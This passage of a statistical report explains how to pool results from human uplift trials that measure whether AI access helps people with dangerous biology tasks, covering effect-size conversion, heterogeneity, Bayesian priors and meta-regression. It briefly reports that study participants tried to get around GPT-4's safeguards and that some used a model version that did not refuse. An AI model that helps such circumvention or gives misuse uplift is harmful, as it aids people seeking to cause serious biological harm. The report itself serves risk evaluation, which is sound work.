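| Whole workflow | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.78 | −0.14 (0.38) |

The three results for growing cells agree well, which is mildly reassuring about the conversion, but they aren't independent evidence because the same people produced all three.

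The conversion is least reliable when few people pass, because the result then depends on the tail of the distribution, where distributions differ most. Suppose performance follows a normal distribution and AI access adds exactly 0.4 standard deviations. The conversion gives 0.35 if half the control arm passes, 0.45 if 5% pass and 0.56 if 1% pass. These errors are not enormous, but they come from the pass mark alone and would look like real differences between trials.

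Active Site's main endpoint also required people to complete three separate tasks, so it is hard to picture as a single cutoff on one scale. The result is very sensitive to individual participants. If five people in the AI arm had finished instead of four, the converted effect would have been −0.01 instead of −0.14.

### How the mix of participants changes the result

The standardized mean difference depends on how much participants differ from each other as well as on how much AI helps them. For example, a trial might enroll equal numbers of novices, who average 30 points without AI, and experts, who average 64. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and AI access adds 8 points for everyone.

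An analyst who looked at either group separately would get an effect of 8/10 = 0.8. Combining the groups would raise the standard deviation to about 20, because it would also reflect the gap between novices and experts. The effect would then be about 0.4, even though AI helped everyone by the same amount.

The existing trials differ in how varied their participants were. Anthropic's virology trials used only biologists with PhDs, while RAND's study included experts, students and novices. A larger standardized effect in the virology trials could partly reflect their more uniform participants.

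Inconsistent grading has a similar effect. If true scores and grading errors each have a standard deviation of 10, the observed standard deviation is about 14, and a gain of 8 points shrinks from 0.8 to 0.57 standard deviations. A trial that averages several graders' scores would therefore tend to show a larger standardized effect than one that uses a single grader.

When trials share a rubric, the simplest solution is to pool the raw differences in points. Otherwise, an analyst can divide each trial's difference by the standard deviation of a similar group, such as novices without AI, if the trials report one.

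### What doubling a score means

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that their ratio is comparable across measures of accuracy, speed and subjective quality. This is reasonable for correct answers or items completed per minute, where zero means that somebody achieved nothing. It doesn't work for most rubrics, because whoever writes the rubric decides what earns a zero.

The ratio of two arms' scores depends on how many easy points the rubric includes. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5, the AI arm scored 0.61 and the control arm about 0.31, a ratio of 1.97. If the rubric had also awarded 0.2 for basic points that everybody included, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.51, a ratio of about 1.6. If instead 0.2 of each original score had come from such points, and Anthropic had left them out of the rubric, the scores would have been 0.41 and 0.11, a ratio of about 3.7. The plans and the standardized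 mean difference would be the same in all three cases, but the ratio could fall on either side of Anthropic's threshold of 2.

Twice the score doesn't mean twice the chance of success either, since the AI arm's protocols still averaged 5.6 critical failures.

Rules about partial credit can change the ratio even when a score of zero means that nothing was right. Several question sets in the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio asked people to pick out every correct statement from a list. Suppose a list has five statements, and AI access raises the chance of judging each one correctly from 60% to 75%. If each correct judgment earns a mark, the AI arm scores 1.25 times as high as the control arm. If only a perfect answer counts, and the five judgments are independent, the success rate rises from 7.8% to 23.7%, a ratio of about 3.1.

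### A common unit is not a common ability

An analyst can express almost any result in standard deviations, but converting a graded plan and a completed laboratory task to that unit doesn't make them measures of the same ability. Similarly, if exercise improved both sleep and blood pressure by 0.3 standard deviations, sleep still wouldn't be a measure of blood pressure.

There is still a reasonable case for pooling them. Growing harmless cells and scoring well on a rubric are both imperfect stand-ins for the ability to cause serious harm, which researchers can't ethically test. Psychologists in the same situation often average several tests that they think reflect one underlying trait, because the average is more reliable than any single test. Active Site did something similar within its own trial. It combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on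 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the uncertainty range included no effect.

But this argument works only if AI's effect on one endpoint predicts its effect on the others. It isn't enough that people who do well on one task also do well on another. Students who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at geometric proofs, but giving everyone a calculator would improve only their arithmetic. AI could be similar, since a model can write much of a plan itself but can't do the physical work in a laboratory.

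The existing results give some reason to worry about this. In Active Site's cloning task, people with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. The effect varied a lot even among tasks done at a computer. In the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it on a test of virology troubleshooting. On a long virology design task, they scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Part of the reason may be that everyone doing the design task received the key paper, which would mean the effect can depend heavily on such details.

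Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before researchers substitute a safe task for a dangerous one, they should show that it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in people's results (a correlation above 0.5). When Active Site's researchers planned their trial, they assumed a correlation of only 0.4 between success at growing cells and success at producing a virus. If that assumption is right, the link between laboratory work and written plans may be weaker still, since those two tasks take place in the same laboratory. Pooling needs a stricter test than this, because the uplift on one task has to predict the uplift on the other. Few existing trials measured more than one kind of endpoint, which such a test requires.

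Pooling without that evidence can produce a misleading average. Converted to standard deviations, the result from Scale AI and SecureBio is about 0.79 (standard error 0.14), and Active Site's laboratory result for the whole workflow is −0.14 (standard error 0.38). The weighted average is 0.68, and a reader who saw only that number would not know that the laboratory estimate was below zero.

A sensible rule is to pool endpoints only if they involve the same kind of work, unless there is evidence that AI's effect on one kind predicts its effect on another. For the existing biology trials, this means separate averages for laboratory work, test questions and written plans. Odds ratios suit laboratory work and test questions, and they can also incorporate data on steps completed. For written plans, the analyst should use differences in raw points if the trials share a rubric and standardized mean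 differences if they don't. If a trial has several endpoints in the same group, the analyst should choose one before seeing the results or use a method that allows for the overlap between them. Anyone who wants a single average across all three groups should publish it alongside the separate ones.

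## How the pooled estimate is calculated

A pooled estimate is a weighted average of the trials' effect sizes. The common-effect model assumes that AI access has the same true effect in every trial, so the results differ only by chance. The random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between trials and estimates its average.

A random-effects model is more realistic than a fixed-effect model for uplift trials, which differ in their AI models, participants and tasks. But it requires an estimate of how much the true effect varies between trials, and a few small trials can't provide a good one.

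### The common-effect average

Suppose five trials report these invented risk ratios, each with a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. (A trial with 50 people in each arm would have about this standard error if seven people succeeded in each.)

| Trial | Risk ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| D | 2.46 | 0.9 |
| E | 3.00 | 1.1 |

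Call each trial's estimate *y*, its standard error *s* and the number of trials *k*. The symbol Σ means "add up over all the trials". The calculation has three steps:

1. Each trial's weight is w = 1/s² = 1/0.25 = 4.
2. The pooled estimate is Σwy / Σw = 0.4.
3. Its standard error is √(1/Σw) = √(1/20) = 0.22.

Converted back to a ratio, the pooled estimate is 1.49, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.31.

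### Measuring heterogeneity

The five estimates would differ somewhat even if the true effects were identical. Cochran's Q compares the actual differences with what chance would produce:

Q = Σw(y − pooled estimate)² = 4 × (0.8² + 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.7²) = 6.56.

If the true effects were identical, Q would average k − 1, which is 4 here. The excess of 2.56 suggests some heterogeneity, but chance alone would produce a Q at least this large about 16% of the time.

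A non-significant Q is weak evidence that the true effects are the same. If they varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, five trials of this size would produce a significant Q only about 22% of the time.

I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 2.56 / 6.56 = 39%.

I² doesn't measure how large the real differences between trials are. If each trial had four times as many participants and the true effects varied just as much, I² would typically be around 72%, because less of the variation would be due to chance. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, therefore treat I² as a relative measure. A low I² from small trials is weak evidence that the true effects are similar. I² is also erratic when there are few trials. With five equally precise trials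 and no heterogeneity, it would exceed 30% about 22% of the time.

The between-study variance, τ², does measure the size of the differences. A common formula for it, the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 2.56 / 16 = 0.16.

If the estimate of τ² is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. Here its square root, τ, is 0.4, so about 95% of true effects would lie within 0.78 of the average on the logarithmic scale, or within a factor of 2.2 in either direction.

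### The random-effects average

The random-effects model adds τ² to each trial's own variance, so each weight becomes

w = 1/(s² + τ²) = 1/(0.25 + 0.16) = 2.44.

The five trials still have equal weights, so the pooled risk ratio stays at 1.49. But the standard error rises from 0.22 to √(1/(5 × 2.44)) = 0.29, and the 95% interval widens to 0.85–2.61.

Larger trials can only partly reduce this standard error. Even if all five trials were infinitely large, it would be √(0.16/5) = 0.18, because five true effects are a small sample of the effects that trials could have. For the same total number of participants, adding trials reduces the standard error more than enlarging them. Quadrupling the size of each trial would lower it to 0.21, while running 20 trials of the original size would lower it to 0.14.

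When trials differ in size, adding τ² also makes their weights more equal, which gives small trials more influence than they have in the common-effect model. If the smallest trials are the least reliable, this extra influence can make the average worse.

### The prediction interval

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect. A developer planning to test a new model may care more about the effect in that particular trial, which could be well above or below the average. The prediction interval covers both sources of uncertainty:

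pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

Here SE is the standard error of the pooled estimate, and *t* is a multiplier larger than the usual 1.96, to allow for the small number of trials. *t* commonly comes from the *t* distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives 3.18 for five trials. The interval is then 0.4 ± 3.18 × 0.49 on the logarithmic scale, or risk ratios from 0.31 to 7.1. In a new trial, the true effect of AI access could plausibly range from cutting success by two-thirds to increasing it sevenfold.

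Only part of this width comes from uncertainty about the average and tau. Even if both were exactly 0.4, AI access would reduce success in about one trial in six.

### Pooling two real trials

The formulas can work badly with real data. One example is pooling Active Site's result for the whole workflow with Scale AI and SecureBio's result for accuracy on biology problems.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports an odds ratio of 4.16, which can't be pooled directly with Active Site's risk ratio of 0.79.

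The matching odds ratio for Active Site's trial is (4/73) / (5/71) = 0.78. The inputs are:

| Trial | Odds ratio | Logarithm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 0.78 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 4.16 | 1.43 | 0.24 |

The common-effect odds ratio is about 3.4, with an interval from 2.2 to 5.4. Scale AI and SecureBio's trial gets 89% of the weight, so the average mostly reflects its result. The calculation assumes that both trials share the same true odds ratio. That assumption is probably false, because their results differ by more than chance would easily explain (Q = 5.2, p = 0.02), so the estimate is probably less precise than the interval suggests.

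In the random-effects model, tau is about 1.07 and Active Site's share of the weight rises from 11% to 43%. The pooled odds ratio falls to 2.0, with an interval from 0.4 to 10, so AI access could more than halve the odds of success or multiply them by ten. Converting both results to risk ratios, assuming the control arm's accuracy was exactly 5%, gives similar averages of about 3.2 and 1.9.

Neither average is useful, because the trials measured different kinds of work. The prediction interval can't be calculated by the usual convention, because two trials leave zero degrees of freedom.

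### Why a few trials cannot pin down tau

Tau is a standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from two to five numbers. It is even harder when each number is uncertain, because the analyst has to separate real differences between trials from differences due to chance.

The table shows how often the DerSimonian-Laird estimate goes badly wrong when the true tau is 0.4 and every trial has a standard error of 0.5:

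| Number of trials | Chance that the estimate is zero | Chance that the estimate is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 11% |
| 5 | 34% | 7% |
| 11 | 19% | 2% |

If the estimated between-trial variance is zero, the random-effects model reduces to the common-effect model. A researcher who pooled five such trials would have about a one in three chance of concluding that there was no heterogeneity.

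An interval for tau makes the problem clearer. One standard method, the Q-profile, includes every value of tau reasonably compatible with Q. This interval runs from 0 to about 1.8 for the five invented trials and from about 0.1 to 38 for the two real trials, though a tau of 38 would be absurd.

The usual confidence interval for the average is often too narrow because it treats the between-study variance (tau squared) as known, as Partlett and Riley (2016) point out in *Random effects meta-analysis*. According to the tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, the DerSimonian-Laird method also tends to underestimate this variance when there are fewer than about ten studies, which makes false positives more likely.

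### The Hartung-Knapp correction

The Hartung-Knapp correction changes the confidence interval but not the pooled estimate. It first calculates

q = Σw(y − pooled estimate)² / (k − 1),

using the random-effects weights. It then multiplies the standard error by √q and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This value is 2.78 for five trials, 4.30 for three and 12.71 for two.

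In the five-trial example, q is exactly 1, so the correction only changes the multiplier. The interval widens from 0.85–2.61 to 0.67–3.30.

The usual way to judge such a method is by its coverage, which is how often its 95% intervals contain the true average. If all the trials are equally precise, coverage can be worked out without a simulation. These are the results for trials with a standard error of 0.5:

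| Number of trials | True tau | Common-effect interval | Standard random-effects interval | Hartung-Knapp interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 62% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 62% | 89% | 95% |

Hartung-Knapp works perfectly here because it uses the spread of the estimates rather than a separate estimate of tau. Real trials are rarely so similar in size. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 11 trials, with 10,000 repetitions for each combination of settings. In some settings, the largest trials were ten times the size of the smallest. Coverage was close to 95% when the trials were equal in size but lower when their sizes varied, especially with few trials.

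The correction can also make an interval much too narrow if the trials happen to agree. Suppose two trials with standard errors of 0.5 report log risk ratios of 0.40 and 0.42. The common-effect interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.75 to 3.0, but the Hartung-Knapp interval runs from 1.33 to 1.71, which is narrower than two such imprecise trials can justify.

A modified version prevents this by raising q to 1 whenever q is below 1. Röver and colleagues recommend it when there are few trials and their precision is unequal. In their simulations with the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, the modification changed 31% to 82% of the intervals, depending on the settings.

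The paper also gives a real example in which using the modified interval changed the conclusion. Three studies had examined the link between a genetic variant and juvenile arthritis, and the estimate of tau was zero. The standard and ordinary Hartung-Knapp intervals both excluded "no association", but the modified interval included it.

With two trials, the modified version usually gives an interval too wide to be useful. In the example of the two agreeing trials, its interval would run from about 0.02 to 134. When Active Site's trial is combined with the one by Scale AI and SecureBio, q is 1, so the ordinary and modified intervals are identical. Both run from an odds ratio of about 0.00005 to about 76,000, a range that includes every effect anyone would have thought plausible beforehand. Röver and colleagues report that other researchers regard the two-trial problem as effectively unsolved.

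### Prior distributions for tau

Another approach, Bayesian analysis, uses outside information about tau. Before seeing the trial results, the analyst chooses a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of tau is. The analyst then updates this distribution with the trial results and averages over all possible values of tau instead of choosing one. The resulting range for the pooled effect is called a credible interval.

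A common prior for tau is the half-normal, which is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) uses such priors for small sets of trials on rare diseases. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 gives a 95% probability that tau is below 0.98. If the average odds ratio is 1, most trials' true odds ratios lie between 0.46 and 2.2 when tau is 0.4, and between 0.14 and 7.1 when tau is 1.

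Researchers can also base the prior on how much results varied in earlier meta-analyses, the subject of *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022). A prior that treats all values of tau as equally likely needs no outside evidence, but according to *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), it gives a usable answer only with at least three trials.

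Seide and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations of 2, 3, 5 and 10 trials. They used half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1 and repeated each scenario 2,000 times. When true effects varied, standard random-effects intervals mostly had coverage below 95%, especially when the trials differed in size. The Bayesian intervals had better coverage in every scenario except some with very large heterogeneity. They were wider than the standard intervals but usually much narrower than the Hartung-Knapp ones.

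These benefits depend on a reasonable prior. In simulations of drug trials, *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) found coverage close to 95% when the prior had a scale of 0.5 and the true tau was 0.4. The intervals were too narrow to reach 95% coverage when the true tau was larger than the prior suggested, and wider than necessary when it was smaller.

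The best-documented priors for how much true effects vary between trials come from medicine, where the trials in a meta-analysis usually test similar treatments for the same condition. Uplift trials might use AI models released two years apart on quite different tasks, so their true effects may well vary more, and a medical prior seems more likely to understate that variation than to overstate it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's large meta-analysis of ordinary work could be a better source for a prior, though effects on misuse tasks may not vary in the same way.

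Putting a prior on tau narrows the pooled result for the two real trials, but the result depends heavily on the prior because two trials contain so little information about tau. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 for tau and a flat prior on the average, the pooled odds ratio is about 2.7, with a credible interval from 0.7 to 6.8. Doubling the scale to 1 gives an odds ratio of 2.4, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.

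With three to five trials, a sensible approach is to report the modified Hartung-Knapp interval alongside a Bayesian analysis under at least two priors, fixed before anyone sees the results. *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) also recommends showing the results of more conventional methods, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters. If there are only two trials and they disagree, it is usually better to report them separately.

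### Trials with few or no successes

The formulas so far assume that each trial's estimate roughly follows a bell curve and has a reliable standard error. Both assumptions fail when almost nobody succeeds. If an arm has no successes, the analyst also has to add an arbitrary amount to the counts.

The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this by combining the counts before calculating a ratio. If *a* of the *n₁* people in the AI arm and *c* of the *n₂* people in the control arm succeed, and *N* is the total number of people in the trial, the pooled risk ratio is

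Σ(a × n₂/N) / Σ(c × n₁/N).

Suppose three trials each have ten people per arm, with these successes:

| Trial | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 1 |

The numerator is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3 and the denominator is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the pooled risk ratio is 3. The 95% interval is still very wide, from about 0.6 to 14, but no trial needed adjusting.

The inverse-variance method from the start of this section would give a different answer, which would depend on the correction applied to trial F. Adding half a success and half a failure to each arm of the trial would give a pooled ratio of 2.2, while adding a tenth of each would give 1.8. The ratio falls because a smaller correction increases trial F's standard error and so gives less weight to the trial with the strongest result in favour of AI.

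All the arms in this example have ten people, so adding up the successes (6 against 2) gives the same answer as Mantel-Haenszel. The totals can mislead when the balance between arms varies across trials. If an easy trial put most of its participants in the AI arm and a hard trial put most of them in the control arm, the totals would make AI look helpful even if it had no effect. Mantel-Haenszel prevents this by comparing the arms within each trial.

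Its main drawback is that it assumes a common effect. A binomial mixed model can handle both sparse counts and heterogeneity. It treats the number of successes in each arm as the result of repeated tries with some chance of success, like counting heads in a series of coin flips. For each trial,

log odds of success in the control arm = α, and

log odds of success in the AI arm = α + θ.

Each trial has its own α, which allows for differences in task difficulty, and its own θ, the effect of AI. The values of θ follow a bell curve with the average effect as its mean and τ as its standard deviation. The model allows counts of zero, so the analyst doesn't need to add anything to them.

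Estimating tau from a few trials is still a problem with this model. Seide and colleagues found that such models generally gave slightly narrower intervals than other non-Bayesian methods, and that some of the methods they tested were impractical because the calculations often failed. Adding a prior for tau helps with both problems.

Active Site used this kind of Bayesian model to combine its five tasks, adding a term for each participant's skill. The raw counts gave a risk ratio of 0.79 for the whole workflow, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a model estimate of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The workflow had only nine successes, so the model drew heavily on the individual tasks, most of which favoured AI. This is reasonable if AI's effects on the tasks are related. But if AI helps with growing cells and not with cloning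 DNA, the model would overestimate AI's benefit for the workflow, which requires both.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. But they compared four versions of the model, and the pooled estimates were broadly consistent.

### Several AI arms and one control arm

Some trials, including RAND's study and Anthropic's virology trials of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, compare two or more AI models with a single control arm. If the control arm has, by chance, unusually weak participants, all the models will look better than they are. Their results are therefore correlated, and pooling them as if they were independent makes the average look too precise.

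Anthropic's trials had 10 people with Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview and 6 in the control arm. Measured in standard deviations of individual scores, the variances of the two effects are

1/10 + 1/6 = 0.27 for Opus 4.6, and

1/12 + 1/6 = 0.25 for Mythos Preview.

Both variances include the same 1/6 from the control arm. This shared part is the covariance of the two results, so their correlation is 0.167 / √(0.267 × 0.25) = 0.65.

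An analyst who ignored this correlation would calculate a standard error of 0.36 for the average effect of the two models, instead of the correct 0.46. The 95% interval would extend 0.70 standard deviations on either side of the estimate rather than 0.90, only because the analysis counted six people twice.

The simplest solution is to merge the AI arms and compare all 22 people with the 6 controls, which gives the correct standard error of √(1/22 + 1/6) = 0.46. But merging hides any difference between the models. Another option is to split the control arm and compare each model with three controls. This also gives a standard error of about 0.46 and keeps the models separate, but it makes each model's result look less precise than it is.

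A better method is to keep both results at full precision and enter their covariance into the pooling model. For graded scores, the covariance is the variance of the control arm's scores divided by the number of participants in that arm. For log risk ratios, it is 1/c − 1/n₂, where *c* is the number of successes in the control arm and *n₂* is the number of participants in it. For log odds ratios, it is 1/c + 1/d, where *d* is the number of failures in the control arm. These covariances can usually be calculated from a published report if it gives the control arm's size and results.

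We can compare the two models directly, without the control arm. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1/10 + 1/12) = 0.43. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups were similar to begin with.

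## Differences between models, participants and tasks

Tau measures how much the true effect of AI access varies between trials, but not why it varies. Uplift trials differ in the AI model, its safeguards, the participants, their training, the time limit, the control arm's tools and the task. Any of these could change the effect.

The best evidence about a feature comes from a comparison within one trial, such as a comparison of two models that the same team tested on the same task. Comparisons between trials are weaker evidence because many things differ at once. None of the misuse trials described so far randomly assigned people to different safeguards, amounts of training or time limits.

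### Models and safeguards

A more capable model should produce a larger effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested two models on the same planning task and found no significant benefit from either, but its comparison of the two models was very imprecise. Eight teams had AI and four had only the internet, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, an online summary. If four teams used each model, the standard error of the difference between the models was √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71 standard deviations. The study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

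Anthropic's virology series gives a slightly better hint that newer models help more. People using Claude Mythos Preview averaged fewer critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.6, and both groups had three days. However, Anthropic may not have assigned people to the groups at random.

Safeguards should shrink the effect, because refusals take up time and withhold answers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) comes closest to testing this. Students used the standard GPT-4, and experts used a version that didn't refuse. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. But the experts' version differed in other ways too, such as writing longer lists and more readily citing sources.

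Safeguards may matter less when people can switch between models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, two of the four models given a virology design task without a human user refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could try another model after a refusal, which may be why so few reported difficulty.

### Expertise and skill with AI

Expertise could increase or decrease the effect of AI access. Novices have more to learn from a model, but experts can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers. In OpenAI's study, AI access raised the experts' accuracy more than the students', which seems to favour the second explanation.

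The comparison between experts and students is confounded because only the experts had the version of the model that didn't refuse. The groups also differed in their experience with AI, as about half of the students used language models every day and very few of the experts did. OpenAI avoids drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, partly because its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

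Chance can also make two groups' gains differ. With about 25 people per arm, the standard error of each group's gain is 0.28 standard deviations, and the standard error of the difference between the gains is 0.40. The gains would have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to reach statistical significance.

In Active Site's cell-growing task, the effect of AI did not vary significantly with participants' experience of biology (p = 0.27) or of AI (p = 0.12), according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. But all the participants were novices in biology, so the trial couldn't show how experts would have fared.

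Skill with AI should increase the effect. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. The direct evidence for this is weak. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). But heavy use could reflect difficulty as much as skill, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea.

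Scale AI and SecureBio's trial suggests that participants' skill at using models could matter a lot. On one set of questions, models scored 0.605 alone, while novices using models scored 0.422. People who knew when to trust the models would presumably have scored closer to the models alone.

Training participants to use AI should also increase uplift. Active Site trained both arms to use AI, and OpenAI taught its participants about prompting, common errors and ways around safeguards. Neither trial compared trained and untrained participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

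### Time, tools and the kind of work

Extra time can widen or narrow the gap between the arms. Scale AI and SecureBio asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. On most sets of tasks, scores improved over time in the AI arm and barely changed in the control arm, so the gap grew. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the gap seems to have shrunk. The risk ratio was 3 after one attempt and either 2 or 1.3 after two, depending on which published count is right.

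These results are compatible, because more time lets the control arm catch up when a task is achievable without AI, but mainly benefits the people who have AI when it isn't.

Better tools for the control arm should shrink the effect. Scale AI and SecureBio found a gain on every set of tasks except the one for which everybody received the key paper. Many search engines now put AI-written summaries above the results, but Active Site and Scale AI both withheld these summaries from their control arms. A trial that allowed them would measure the benefit of a chatbot over a search engine that already contains some AI.

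Active Site's results suggest that AI's effect depends on whether the model's answers are correct as well as on whether the work is physical. Participants got useful instructions for growing cells, which is hands-on work, but struggled with cloning DNA, where the models had to analyse sequences and often got them wrong. AI should help less with physical laboratory work than with work on paper, but no trial has measured both in the same people.

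### Two trials with similar models and different results

Active Site's trial and the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio both gave novices models from around mid-2025, including several of the same ones. But the odds ratio was 0.78 for completing the laboratory workflow in Active Site's trial and 4.16 for accuracy on the computer tasks in the other. The second ratio is 5.3 times the first (95% interval 1.3 to 22).

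Active Site's main endpoint had only nine successes, so part of the gap could be due to chance. But much of the gap remains even with the researchers' more favourable estimate for a typical laboratory task, a risk ratio of 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). If the control arm's accuracy was 5%, the odds ratio from Scale AI and SecureBio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.6 (interval 2.4 to 5.3).

Model generation can't explain this difference. If anything, Active Site's participants had slightly newer models, because the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. Here is how the trials compare on other features:

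| Feature | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio | Could it explain the larger effect in the second trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | On | No, safeguards should shrink the effect |
| Control arm's access to AI | Blocked on the device and network | Forbidden, with less technical control | No, cheating should shrink the effect |
| Skill with AI | Four hours of training | Some people had experience of testing or prompting models | Possibly |
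| Time | Eight weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Possibly, if the control arm needed longer |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Questions and coding | Yes |

The kind of work most likely explains the difference. In Scale AI and SecureBio's study, about 80% of the participants with AI access asked the models for direct answers to key questions, and a correct answer earned credit even if the participant understood none of it. In the laboratory, participants still had to turn a correct answer into living cells or a finished sample.

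Incentives may also explain part of the gap. Most people answering Scale AI and SecureBio's written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for good performance, and they could stop if they were making no progress. Someone stuck without AI had little reason to persist. With only two trials, though, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from incentives, skill or the tasks.

### Relating the effect to trial features

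Meta-regression tries to separate such causes by fitting a line through the results of many trials. With one feature, *x*, the model is

y = a + bx + u + e.

Here *y* is a trial's estimated effect, *a* is the expected effect when *x* is zero, and *b* is the change in the expected effect for each one-unit increase in *x*. The term *u* is the remaining difference between true effects, and *e* is the error due to chance.

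The five invented trials from the previous section had log risk ratios of −0.4, −0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the models in them score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively, on some test of AI capability. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.4, so each extra point multiplies the risk ratio by about 1.5. The line fits so well that the estimate of tau falls from 0.4 to zero.

Now suppose that the first two trials left safeguards on and the last three removed them. The analyst can use either feature to explain the results, or both together:

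| Features in the model | Risk ratio per capability point (95% interval) | Risk ratio for removing safeguards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 1.49 (1.09 to 2.03) | Not included |
| Safeguards only | Not included | 2.95 (1.21 to 7.22) |
| Both | 1.35 (0.73 to 2.51) | 1.40 (0.23 to 8.36) |

AI model capability and safeguards are each significant when tested alone, but neither is significant when the regression includes both. The trials with better AI models are mostly the ones without safeguards, so the data can't show which feature matters. Even with ten trials in this pattern, the intervals for both effects would still include 1. If capability and safeguards were perfectly correlated, no number of trials could separate their effects.

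The real trials have the same problem. RAND's and OpenAI's studies used models from about 2023, mostly with safeguards, and OpenAI's participants had at most five hours. Anthropic's recent virology trials used much newer models without safeguards, and biologists with PhDs had 16 hours. A regression on all seven features discussed here would have to estimate eight numbers from about ten results. Testing the features one at a time wouldn't solve this, because even if none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

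Choosing a capability score is also difficult. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* found that models' scores on writing laboratory instructions correlated with their general reasoning ability. A general score might therefore be an adequate substitute for a biological one, but it would be hard to tell from a regression which ability produces uplift. Active Site's trial has no obvious score, because its participants could choose among models from three companies.

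With about ten trials, an analyst could reasonably examine one feature, chosen in advance, and treat the result as a hypothesis. Comparisons within a single trial would be far more informative.

### Linking trials through a shared comparison

Network meta-analysis can combine trials that compare different things if a chain of shared comparisons connects them. If one trial compares an old model with the internet alone and another compares a new model with the old one, the analyst can add the two results to estimate the effect of the new model compared with the internet alone.

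Suppose the old model beats the internet by 0.2 standard deviations and the new model beats the old one by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.25. The new model's estimated advantage over the internet is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35. If a third trial compares the new model with the internet directly, the analyst can check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree and then average them.

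A network meta-analysis could include some trials that an ordinary meta-analysis has to leave out. For example, Reflection's comparison of its Beam model with Kimi K3 doesn't measure uplift, but it would contribute to a network if another trial compared either model with the internet alone.

Trials that share a control condition can also be used to compare two models indirectly. If one model beats the internet control by 0.6 standard deviations and another beats it by 0.2, the estimated difference between them is 0.4. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that when reviewers ask about a different model, researchers can't just rerun a human trial as they would a benchmark. Indirect comparisons would help with this problem.

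The method assumes that the trials are alike in everything else that changes the effect. If the first trial used novices and the second used experts, the sum of their results would describe neither group. The shared condition must also be the same in both trials. An "internet only" condition in 2026 could be quite different from one in 2023 if the later search engine provides AI summaries.

Long chains are imprecise too. In a chain of four trials, the first might compare a model with the internet, and each later trial might compare a new generation of model with its predecessor. If each comparison has a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.25, each trial is unlikely to find a significant effect. The chain estimates the total gain of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.5, so even the total would usually be non-significant. One trial of the latest model against the internet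 would estimate the same gain with a standard error of 0.25. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem, because small changes in the reference point can hide a large overall change.

### Is an average of unlike trials meaningless?

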